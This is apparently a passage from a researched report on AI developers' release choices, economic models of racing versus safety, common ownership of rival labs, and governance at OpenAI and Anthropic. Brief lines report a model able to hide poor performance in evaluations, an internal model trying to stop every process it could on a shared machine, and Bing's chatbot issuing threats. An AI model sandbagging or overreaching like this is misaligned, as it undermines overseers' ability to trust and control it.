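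The two releases show that companies under competitive pressure can make different choices. They also show how briefly one company's restraint can delay public access. Within weeks of Anthropic's decision, the public could use an OpenAI model with similar abilities, and OpenAI's safeguards were the only protection against misuse. Anthropic's restriction still gave software companies time to repair the flaws that Mythos had found.

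Limiting access also has drawbacks. Central banks and intelligence agencies outside the United States worried that they were at a disadvantage without Mythos, and a leak that April raised doubts about whether Anthropic could keep the model secure. Sam Altman, whose company was selling the rival product, described talk of such dangers as "incredible marketing". Caution may have helped Anthropic's reputation, as he suggested, but that doesn't make the restriction less useful.

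OpenAI staged the release of GPT-6 Astra by limiting both who could use it and what it would do. A limited set of organisations received it on 3 September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* promised access for paying ChatGPT users and software developers "over the coming days", which is too short a gap to find many problems. The limits on what the model would do were more substantial. The public version does not build working demonstrations of how to exploit a security flaw, and Futurum's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI planned to offer fuller hacking functions later to vetted users.

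OpenAI also required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model does what people intend, before staff could use it. The evaluation simulated more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, and Astra received about half as many serious warnings as Sol. This supports OpenAI's claim that automation can make testing broader as well as faster. But OpenAI designed the test and reported the results itself, and a good score is less reassuring because Astra can hide poor performance.

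### The case for releasing early and gradually

Some faults appear only when many people use a model. OpenAI has long argued for "iterative deployment", in which a developer releases a series of gradually stronger models and learns from each. Altman set out the case in February 2023. Users try things that testers never think of, and governments and companies get time to adapt. If a developer keeps its models secret for years and then releases a very strong one, everybody meets all the problems at once, and mistakes do more harm.

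Bing's chatbot is an example. Its insults and threats led Microsoft to limit conversations within days of the launch that month. The fault was embarrassing but did little damage, and Microsoft could correct it on its own computers. On this view, an extra month of private testing might have found less than a week of public use did.

Gradual release can begin inside a company. During limited internal use, OpenAI recorded low-severity incidents with a model built for long tasks. In one, the model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on a shared machine, but the command timed out. OpenAI restored limited access after further tests. Internal use let the company find the problem during real work without exposing customers to it.

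The argument for gradual release is weaker for harms that a developer can't undo. Microsoft could shorten its chatbot's conversations after release, but nobody can recall instructions for a biological weapon once they are out. Gradual release also requires time to learn from one model before the next arrives, and developers now release new models every few weeks or months. Restricted access to Mythos and the limited functions of Astra's public version keep part of the benefit at lower risk, though a small group of approved users will find fewer faults than the whole public.

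### When customers pay for safety

Companies also invest in safety because accidents cost their customers money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one AI provider sells access to several competing firms. In one example, the firms are travel agencies using a chatbot that might give customers bad legal advice. The provider first chooses how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms can add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

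More safety training makes accidents less likely, but with diminishing returns. A firm's cost per unit of output is a + b/Nᵝ, where N is the effective amount of safety data. Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the cost of accidents that more training could prevent, and β measures how quickly training reduces them. N equals k + nᵖ, where k is the firm's own data, n is the provider's, and p, between 0 and 1, reflects how well the provider's general data carries over to the firm's work.

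Tsoy finds that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. The firm gains those sales, but the industry as a whole does not. With five firms selling fairly similar products (a similarity of 0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1) and β equal to 1, the formulas give a safety level about 53% above the one that maximises industry profit.

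The provider may invest too little because it pays for the training but receives only part of the benefit through its fees. For example, if it charges a flat subscription, captures half of each firm's gain, and p is 0.5, it collects only a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. This holds as long as the firms still add training of their own. The firms would be better off jointly paying the provider to do more, but each negotiates its fee separately.

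"Too much" here means more than is most profitable. Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, so firms that overspend by this standard may still spend less than would be best for the public. Fiercer competition can also reduce total investment in safety, because it lowers firms' profits. The model has only one provider and no launch dates, so it can't show what happens when OpenAI and Anthropic race each other. It does help explain why business customers push developers to fix everyday errors, but Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

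### Why companies underprice rare disasters

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) uses the economics of insurance to explain why customers and courts give companies much less reason to prevent a rare disaster that mostly hurts outsiders. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so has a commercial interest in the subject, though the company did not fund the research.

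A company's owners can't lose more than the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion is about to release a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, and four more weeks of testing would remove the danger. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the owners' expected loss is only $100 million, because the company would be bankrupt long before it paid for all the damage. In the earlier example, a four-week delay cost a developer $520 million when a rival launched and the customers later returned. That is less than the expected harm but more than the owners' expected loss, so the owners would expect to lose money on testing that is worth doing for society.

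A high valuation gives owners somewhat more reason to be careful, since they have more to lose. Trout lists other distortions that make companies less careful. Executives may expect the government to rescue a company that has become too important to fail. Founders tend to be overconfident, and people find it hard to take seriously a disaster that has never happened. One developer's accident could also damage the whole industry's reputation, as Three Mile Island damaged nuclear power's, but that developer would bear only part of the loss.

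An insurer could correct some of this by charging more for a riskier launch or refusing to cover a developer that tests too little. The developer would then pay for the risk before anything went wrong, and longer testing could lower its premium. But insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else pays for the damage. Insurers have little experience to help them estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, and in other markets they have underpriced risks to win customers from each other. Trout therefore doubts that ordinary insurance would make developers safer by default, and favours a specialised insurer that covers only catastrophic risks, with developers legally required to buy the cover.

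## A model of why competing companies go faster than they would choose together

A developer's owners bear only part of the harm from an accident, which weakens their reason to delay deployment. Competition weakens it further, because a developer that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. Economists have built models that combine the two effects, but an example with two companies is enough to show the basic argument.

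### Two companies and one market

Suppose that developers A and B compete for a market worth $200 billion, and that a serious accident at either one would destroy the market for both. The chance of an accident is 10% if both develop slowly, 25% if one goes fast and 40% if both do. Companies that move at the same speed split the market equally, while a fast company takes 70% of it from a slow one. These invented figures give the following expected values:

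| Choices | A's expected value | B's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow | $90bn | $90bn |
| A fast, B slow | $105bn | $45bn |
| A slow, B fast | $45bn | $105bn |
| Both fast | $60bn | $60bn |

Whatever B does, A gains $15 billion by going fast. B can make the same calculation, so both go fast and each ends up with $60 billion instead of $90 billion. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

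When A speeds up alone, the extra danger costs it $15 billion of the value of its original half of the market, but it wins customers worth $30 billion from B. B loses $15 billion to the extra danger and the $30 billion in customers. A therefore ignores half of the damage from the extra danger, and most of what it gains comes from B.

The companies might behave differently with other numbers. If an accident were 60% likely when both went fast, each would get only $40 billion, so a company with a fast rival would do better to stay slow and keep $45 billion. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the race to AGI is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing is not in a company's or country's own interest, because people may overestimate the gain from winning and because racing makes an opponent more likely to race too.

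### From a race between teams to a race between firms

The formal literature on AI races begins with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), which appeared in a journal in 2016. In their model, each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works safely with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

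The risk teams take depends on "enmity", e, which measures how much a team minds another team's success. At e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins. If nobody knows any team's capability, the chance of disaster with n teams is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. If μ and e are both 1, the chance is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity reduces it to zero for two teams and to 60% for five.

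In this model, the race is more dangerous when all teams know one another's capabilities. The risk for two teams in the same example rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader that sees the runner-up is close cuts its precautions. But Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain when firms can respond to each other over time.

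*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) suggests that companies in such a race could cut their spending on responsible development until winning was barely worth it. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that companies could go further. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and above a critical market size they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

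In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and the risk of catastrophe rises. Giving each firm more money also always speeds up development, but its effect on risk reverses at the critical market size. UChicago News reports that when there are few competitors, extra resources may make development safer because firms can also afford to spend more on safety. The same investment could therefore reduce risk in an industry of two or three developers and increase it in a crowded one.

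### How much danger a month of delay must remove

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the effect of shared danger from that of competition and quantifies both. It follows several developers through a "takeoff period", which begins when an AI model can automate machine learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each developer chooses a fixed share of its compute to use for research that makes models more capable. Safety research gets 5% of the compute, and the rest serves customers. A larger capability research share ends the takeoff period sooner but leaves safety researchers less time to learn how to control each new model. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all of them.

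Gan measures danger as a hazard, a rate that adds up over time. For example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which means a probability of catastrophe of about 11%. V is the amount by which this total falls when every developer takes one month longer. The other symbols, with Gan's baseline values, are:

- N, the number of developers (3).
- r, the monthly discount rate, which is the cost of receiving money a month later (0.25%, or 3% a year).
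- B, the value that each developer keeps whoever wins.
- Π, the prize, which is the extra value that goes to whichever developer wins commercial leadership (three times B).
- π, the prize's share of the industry's total value, which equals Π/(Π + NB) (0.5).
- κ, the strength of the contest (0.075 a month). Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e to the power κ, so a one-year lead multiplies them by about 2.5.

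Suppose the developers are level and one of them considers taking another month. Only its own model becomes safer, and that model accounts for one Nth of the danger, so the developer gains V/N. Waiting costs it r. It also loses some of its chance of winning, about κ(N − 1)/N². Multiplying that by the prize and dividing by the developer's expected value, Π/N + B, gives a loss of κ(N − 1)π/N. The developer therefore accepts the month only if

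V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N.

Multiplying both sides by N gives what Gan calls the racing hurdle:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Under a common rule, every developer waits the same month. The full V counts, nobody's odds of winning change, and the only loss is r. The industry as a whole therefore accepts another month of waiting whenever V ≥ r.

In the baseline, Nr is 0.75% and κ(N − 1)π is 7.5%, so a racing developer waits only if V is at least 8.25% a month, which Gan rounds to 8.3%. Under the common rule, 0.25% is enough. Developers acting separately therefore delay a month only if doing so removes at least 33 times as much danger as would be enough if they decided together.

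Suppose B is $500 billion and the prize is $1.5 trillion, so each developer expects to be worth $1 trillion if no catastrophe occurs. If one developer delays by a month, its chance of winning falls from 33.3% to 31.7%, which costs it about $25 billion. The wait itself costs another $2.5 billion.

Delay is worthwhile only if safety research progresses in the extra time. If it made no progress, V would be negative in Gan's calibration, because delay would only lengthen the time that people live with dangerous models. Developers would then not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. Someone who thinks safety research needs stronger models to study, and achieves little while waiting for them, should therefore put V much lower than Gan does.

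*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents another model, in which the shared danger does not restrain the players at all. A failure harms every player, so that harm cancels out when a player compares going first with going second, leaving only the fear of being second. The developers in Gan's model do respond to danger, but each counts only the third of it that falls on itself.

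### How fast the developers go in the simulations

In the baseline, V is higher when developers put more compute into research, so each developer slows down until V has fallen to its hurdle. Gan's simulations give these results:

| Case | Hurdle, % a month | Compute for research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four racing developers | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
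| Three racing developers (baseline) | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing developers | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, contest half as strong | 4.5 | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Three, speed does not affect who wins | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule nearly stops research at first. Development still finishes because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. After 69 months developers have about 2,900 times as much compute, so even the 0.06% left for research is more than their entire original stock. A milder rule, allowed to delay the end of development by at most 12 months, would leave 7.7% of compute for research and result in a 47% probability of catastrophe.

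How much of the danger comes from competition for the prize depends on the order of the calculation. If Gan first makes the prize independent of speed, the probability falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between the race and the common rule. If each developer first counts all the danger from its own research instead of a third, the probability falls to 33%, and making the prize independent of speed then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, competition for the prize accounts for 65% of the gap.

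The order matters because each effect strengthens the other. A developer that ignores two thirds of the danger acts as if every gain from speed were three times as large, including the gain in its chance of winning. Development would be far slower with either effect alone than with both.

The contest also matters less if AI is less dangerous. When Gan sets the probability of catastrophe in the race at 25% instead of 75%, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7% a month. That is still 6.9 times the common rule's hurdle, but the contest's average share of the gap drops to 44%. If the probability is below about 11.8%, the calibration no longer works, because what developers lose by waiting and the danger they don't count are enough to push them past 50% research without any contest.

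That threshold matters because, in surveys Gan cites, AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so the probability in Gan's scenario should be higher. But a reader who thinks it is not much higher can explain why developers hurry without appealing to investors' hopes for a prize.

### One company's restraint

Gan also asks what happens if one of the three developers limits its research while the other two choose freely:

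| Restrained developer's research | Rivals' research | Risk if it acts alone | Risk if all follow the same limit | Share of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

If the rule binds only one of three developers, it achieves somewhat less than a third of what it would achieve if it bound them all. Cutting the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57% would still be worth a great deal to everyone else, but the restrained developer bears the loss.

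Under Gan's payoff formula, the restrained developer's chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1%. Its expected value falls by about a fifth, even after counting its better chance of surviving, while each rival's more than doubles. If all three had slowed to 0.06%, each would have been worth more than three times as much as in the race. Shareholders in the restrained developer would therefore lose money on a policy they would welcome if it applied to all three.

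The rivals slow from 50% to 35% because one competitor has nearly dropped out. Each then has almost an even chance of winning the prize, so it gains slightly less from a further lead and has more to lose in a catastrophe. But if the prize were twice B instead of three times, a small slowdown by one developer would make the other two go slightly faster.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues offer a more optimistic model, in which a company that can convincingly commit to investing more in safety leads its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. But outsiders find it hard to verify how fast a developer is working, which makes such a commitment harder to believe. Even in the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, where participants could see every choice their opponent made, they chose the unsafe option more than half the time.

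In Gan's model, developers would abandon a joint promise as readily as one made alone. At the pace set by the common rule, each developer could gain by speeding up while the others kept their word, so a pledge would need some means of enforcement. Gan applies the same reasoning to the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed.

### How investment raises or lowers the hurdle

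Investors don't appear in Gan's equations, but they affect several quantities in them. The first two changes below increase the number of developers or the prize. The figure for four developers is Gan's, and the rest come from putting new values into Gan's formula with κ kept at 0.075.

| Change from the baseline | Racing hurdle, % a month |
|---|---|
| No change | 8.3 |
| Investors fund a fourth developer | 10.6 |
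| The winner's prize doubles, from 3B to 6B | 10.8 |
| The value that every developer keeps doubles | 5.8 |
| The prize and the value that every developer keeps both double | 8.3 |
| Investors require 8.5% a year instead of 3% | 9.6 |

Funding a fourth developer gives the others another rival whose customers they could win, and it makes each developer responsible for a smaller share of the danger. In Gan's simulation, all four then put 95% of their compute into research, which is the maximum because 5% is reserved for safety. At 10.8%, doubling the prize would push three developers to the same limit.

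The effect of an entrant, however, depends on how much danger we assume it adds. Gan's baseline keeps the industry's total hazard the same at a given research share, regardless of the number of developers. If each new developer instead adds as much danger as the others, the hurdle falls from 8.3% to about 8.0%. Each developer then goes a little slower, but Gan finds that total risk still rises because something could go wrong at more developers.

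A high valuation does not necessarily make developers race. If investors expect every surviving developer to be worth twice as much, the prize and the value that losers keep both double, so the hurdle does not change. The hurdle rises when investors expect one winner to take most of the market. Anything that lets a developer prosper in second place, such as long contracts or customers who are slow to switch, lowers the hurdle.

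Impatient investors also raise the hurdle, though less than an entrant does. If investors required a return of 8.5% a year, roughly the yield on Anthropic's junior debt, the common rule's hurdle would rise too, from 0.25% to 0.71% a month, because waiting would cost the whole industry more.

Some of the money pays for safety research. Gan models the effect of this by raising every developer's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute. The racing developers respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, which leaves nothing for customers, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule, it would be 4%. In the model, investment in safety therefore reduces the risk, but developers offset part of the reduction by racing faster.

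Investors also pay for discoveries that a developer can keep to itself. If every developer published its findings at once, none could get ahead, and Gan calculates that they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, developers publish only some of their findings, and late. Publication also helps foreign rivals, and a fund that expects its return from a developer's lead has little reason to favour it.

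### Investors who own several rivals

An investor with shares in two competing developers loses on one when the other takes its customers. Venture capital firms used to treat investments in direct rivals as a conflict of interest, but Bloomberg's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) names Sequoia Capital and Altimeter Capital among the firms that now make them. By September 2026, at least 95 investors had put money into both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to PitchBook data in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026). They include Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. Many investors in both companies also backed xAI, NDTV reported in June.

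The following arithmetic, which is new and not from Gan's paper, extends Gan's formula to show what such owners would want. Suppose each developer counts a dollar of a rival's expected value as w dollars of its own. At w = 0 the developers are ordinary rivals, and at w = 1 they act like parts of one company.

A developer that delays for a month now counts the added safety for its rivals as well, so its benefit rises from V/N to V[1 + w(N − 1)]/N. The prize it might lose would go to rivals whose gains it partly counts, so that cost shrinks by the factor (1 − w). It accepts the month if

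V ≥ [Nr + (1 − w)κ(N − 1)π] / [1 + w(N − 1)].

With three developers and w = 0.25, the hurdle is about 4.3% a month, roughly half the baseline. The closest case in Gan's simulations has a hurdle of 4.5%, a takeoff period of 29 months and a 49% probability of catastrophe. At w = 1, the formula gives a hurdle of 0.25%, the same as the common rule.

The older model gives a similar result. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, a stake in a rival reduces enmity, because the rival's success is no longer a total loss. With three teams and μ equal to 1, lowering enmity (e) from 1 to 0.75 reduces the modelled probability of disaster from 67% to 56%.

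A weight of 0.25 is realistic for at least one investor. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and about 5% of OpenAI, so a dollar gained by OpenAI is worth about 0.34 times as much to Amazon as a dollar gained by Anthropic. Amazon also holds convertible notes that would raise its stake in Anthropic to 23.8%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. With those notes included, the weight is 0.21.

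Microsoft's interests are much more one-sided. It owns 27% of OpenAI, while the $5 billion it committed to Anthropic in 2025 would have bought about 1.4% at the reported valuation. For OpenAI, this implies a weight of only 0.05 on Anthropic, which would lower the hurdle to 7.2%.

But an investor's preference affects development only if the developer acts on it. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and Asianet Newsable notes that the founders keep control through a separate class of share. If Anthropic's managers ignore OpenAI's value when they set their pace, w is zero at Anthropic whatever Amazon prefers. Developers have sometimes had more bargaining power than their investors from the start. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the investment firm Sound Ventures got permission from the chief executives of both Anthropic and OpenAI before backing Anthropic as well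 as OpenAI.

Evidence from the drug industry suggests that common owners can slow companies down. Li, Liu and Taylor (2023) found that venture capital firms with stakes in competing drug start-ups held back projects and withheld money from the start-up that was behind. The effect was limited to markets with few competitors and to investors with larger stakes. In an earlier version of the study, they reported that 39% of the start-ups shared an investor with a close competitor.

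Frontier AI has few competitors and very high research costs, two conditions under which the effect was stronger in the drug industry. But a drug start-up usually needs its investors' next payment to continue, while Anthropic has such large reserves that a shareholder refusing it money would barely slow it. OpenAI depends more on new capital, so a few large backers acting together could slow it more. So far the common owners have not visibly used that power. Coatue, which holds shares in both companies, joined OpenAI's funding round in November 2026.

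Suppliers such as Nvidia and Amazon that own shares in AI developers also have a reason to oppose a slowdown. They would lose orders for chips and computing power if slower progress led developers to expect fewer customers.

Common owners may even have sped up the race by funding more competitors. Two developers with separate owners have a hurdle of 5.0%. If investors fund a third, the hurdle rises to 8.3%, and under the formula it falls back below 5.0% only if w exceeds about 0.19. If a fund holds small stakes in three developers but influences none of them, it has added a competitor and left each developer's incentive to win unchanged.

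Google can act on its stake in Anthropic without votes there, because it decides how fast to develop its own models. With a 13.4% holding, it gets back some of what Gemini loses to Claude. If the three developers are level and Google counts each dollar of Anthropic's value as 13.4 cents, its hurdle falls from 8.3% to about 6.8%. The effect is modest, and it requires Google's managers to consider the Anthropic investment when they allocate chips to Gemini.

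### How much weight the numbers can bear

Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the three developers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes them as inputs to an illustrative scenario. They are not estimates for any real developer. The paper's finding that racing triples or quadruples the speed of development therefore depends on the scenario's assumptions about how AI will improve.

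The value of κ has even less independent support. Gan assumed that racing developers would put half their compute into research, then chose the κ that produced that result. Waiting costs and uncounted danger explain only 0.75% of the 8.3% hurdle, so the contest had to account for the rest, and the calculation is not evidence that developers race mainly for a prize.

Sales figures allow a rough check of Gan's baseline, in which one month's delay costs a developer 2.5% of its expected value by lowering its chance of winning. For a company worth $1.1 trillion, the lowest estimate of Anthropic's value at its listing, that is about $27 billion. The most expensive four-week delay in the earlier illustration cost about $3.2 billion, though that was a delay in release, and a delay in development could cost far more. If $3.2 billion were the right figure, the racing hurdle would be about 1.6% a month.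 That is more than six times the common rule's hurdle, so the argument that companies go too fast would still hold, but the contest would have a much smaller effect.

The calibration also fails in some plausible cases. If the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes 50% research a stable choice, and the median forecasts that Gan cites for this period range from 9 to 18 months. When Gan keeps κ at 0.075 rather than refitting it, developers race at the 95% limit if the takeoff period is 9 or 12 months.

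The model omits customer revenue during the takeoff period from the developers' payoffs. Including it could make slowing down less costly, because compute taken from research could serve paying customers, or more costly, because new models have brought in most of Anthropic's recent revenue. Each developer in the model also fixes its research share for the whole period, whereas real companies can speed up when a rival does.

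Gan's working paper is dated November 2026. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and reports checking all of its output. The hurdle formula is short enough to verify by hand. The simulated months and probabilities are harder to reproduce without the code, although Gan provides an interactive version online.

Gan's results concern how fast companies develop AI. The prize in the model depends on when a developer reaches a given capability, and the formula does not determine when the public gets access to an AI system.

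## How shareholders influence management, and who can refuse them

Shareholders rarely decide when a developer releases a model, but they can reward or punish the managers who do. Investors can vote out directors, refuse to join the next funding round, or sell their shares and lower the price. Employees who own shares can threaten to leave. OpenAI and Anthropic each have bodies meant to let the company put its mission ahead of such pressure. Only OpenAI's has been seriously tested, in November 2023, when its board dismissed the chief executive against the wishes of investors and staff. Within five days, three of the four directors responsible had lost their seats.

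### How investors' wishes reach a release decision

At most companies, shareholders elect the directors, who hire and can dismiss the chief executive. An investor who wants an earlier launch has to persuade the directors or replace them. Neither is easy at the two standalone developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of OpenAI's directors, while an independent trust and the founders control board elections at Anthropic.

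Investors have more influence over OpenAI through its need for money. At its third-quarter rate of operating losses, the $15 billion it raised in November 2026 would last about four months. Managers know that the next funding round will go better with a strong new model on sale, even if no investor mentions a release date. Anthropic has large reserves and the proceeds of its listing, so it could do without a reluctant investor for much longer.

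Employees can push for faster or slower deployment. OpenAI pays its staff partly in shares, so employees who hope to sell soon have a reason to dislike any delay that would lower the price. Others resign because they think their company is moving too fast. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit on 8 September 2026 and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*.

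### How share prices respond to AI news

Anthropic's shares began trading only on 19 November 2026, so most of the evidence on market prices comes from larger companies.

| Date | News | Move that day | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 February 2023 | An advertisement for Google's Bard contains a mistake | Alphabet −8% | Microsoft had presented its new Bing the day before |
| 17 November 2023 | OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman | Microsoft −2% | The shares rose 2% on the next trading day |
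| 7 December 2023 | Investors react to Google's first Gemini model, presented a day earlier | Alphabet +5% | The Nasdaq index also rose, by 1.4% |
| 26 February 2024 | Google has stopped Gemini from drawing people, after historically inaccurate pictures | Alphabet −4% | Google had announced this four days earlier |
| 27 January 2025 | DeepSeek's cheap R1 model alarms investors | Nvidia −17% | R1 had been out for a week, and the shares rose 9% the next day |

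Economists use event studies to try to separate the effect of such news on a share price from everything else that moves it. They estimate how far the share would have moved with the market that day and attribute the rest to the news. If Alphabet normally moved in line with the Nasdaq, Gemini would account for a little under four percentage points of the rise in December 2023. The method can't divide a move between news items that arrive together. On 8 February 2023, investors could have been reacting to the mistake, to Bing, or to a Google presentation in Paris that disappointed many of them.

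Both falls in Alphabet's share price followed visible errors, so investors punish careless launches as well as late ones. That gives managers a reason to test for embarrassing mistakes, but much less reason to look for a rare and catastrophic fault, which investors can't see until it causes harm.

Calls to slow down can also affect share prices. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 12 September 2026 urging the industry to pace itself, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. AI shares then fell sharply on Wall Street, Dagens PS reports. The essay appeared on a Saturday, a few days after Coxon's resignation, so investors may have been reacting to either or both when trading resumed. They may have expected slower growth or stricter regulation, or begun to take the dangers more seriously.

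The early evidence on Anthropic's valuation concerns slower growth rather than delay. When the company reported slower third-quarter growth, prediction markets, where people bet on its future value, implied a fall of about 4%, according to thezvi. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, that is $60 billion, almost 20 times the loss in the costliest four-week delay calculated earlier. A fall in the share price takes no cash from the company, but it makes the people who run it poorer. Each of the seven founders kept about 240 million shares and options after the listing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO: Shares of founders and insiders before and after the offering*. At $83 a share, a 10% fall would cost each of them about $2 billion on paper, although they have pledged 80% of their holdings to charity.

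### The OpenAI crisis of November 2023

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's commercial company. The board's duty was to OpenAI's mission, and no investor had a seat on the board. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned the same day. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

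Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. When talks failed on Sunday night, the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Satya Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft. By Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board that kept only Adam D'Angelo from the old one.

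Microsoft, which had no vote at OpenAI, influenced it by offering to hire all its staff. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and owned the computers OpenAI used for its research. If the staff had moved, the nonprofit would have kept legal control of a company with few people left to run it.

The staff also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after he returned. Many employees were loyal to Altman or thought the board had acted badly, so nobody can tell how many would have signed without the prospect of a payout.

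The crisis is weaker evidence about safety than people often suppose. Shear said that the board had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement on safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board, concluded in March 2024 that the previous board had acted because trust had broken down, not because of product safety or the pace of development. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, said that May that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

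The November 2023 crisis at OpenAI doesn't show whether the board could have stopped a model's release, because nobody asked it to. Postponing a launch is a much smaller step than dismissing a popular chief executive, and staff might have accepted it. But the board would have needed to know about the launch beforehand. The only known delay was to OpenAI's store for customised chatbots, which was planned for that month but opened in January because of the disruption.

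*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports on a paper in which Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School and Idan Reiter draw a stronger conclusion, that OpenAI's directors harmed the cause they meant to protect. Altman stayed, while several leading researchers and the directors most concerned with safety left. Fried and Reiter compare OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, whose independent directors could override its owner, Unilever, on social questions. In 2021 they refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Unilever overrode them a year later and gave that partner permanent rights.

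Fried and Reiter found only three companies that have ever given such guardians power over investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. That is too few to establish a pattern, and nobody knows how OpenAI would have developed if its board had not fired Altman.

### Who can stop a release at OpenAI now

Under OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, the OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove all the directors of the commercial company. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. OpenAI agreed to these terms with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.

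Formally, the committee has more direct power over releases than any other body at the two companies. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but only observes meetings of the company's board, so he has some distance from commercial decisions. In November 2025 he declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release. OpenAI called off the October 2026 launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, but press reports attribute the decision to the company, not the committee.

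Fried told Gioino that the Foundation's directors are no more constrained than their predecessors were in 2023. He expects little conflict soon, because Altman chose the current board and nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board. That overlap also makes a refusal less likely. Fried suspects that OpenAI would ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement if its structure lowered the price of a future listing.

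The Foundation received about 26% of OpenAI in the restructuring, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and its charitable work depends on that wealth. Investors can't vote the Foundation out, but a delay that made OpenAI less valuable would also reduce the Foundation's wealth.

### Who can stop a release at Anthropic

Anthropic has separated ownership from control more elaborately, with five classes of shares. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the arrangement as "novel".

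Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so it must weigh profit against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors who delay a profitable model for safety therefore have a good defence if shareholders sue, but the law doesn't require them to delay. Only shareholders can sue over how the directors strike this balance, so a member of the public who thinks a model is too dangerous cannot. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

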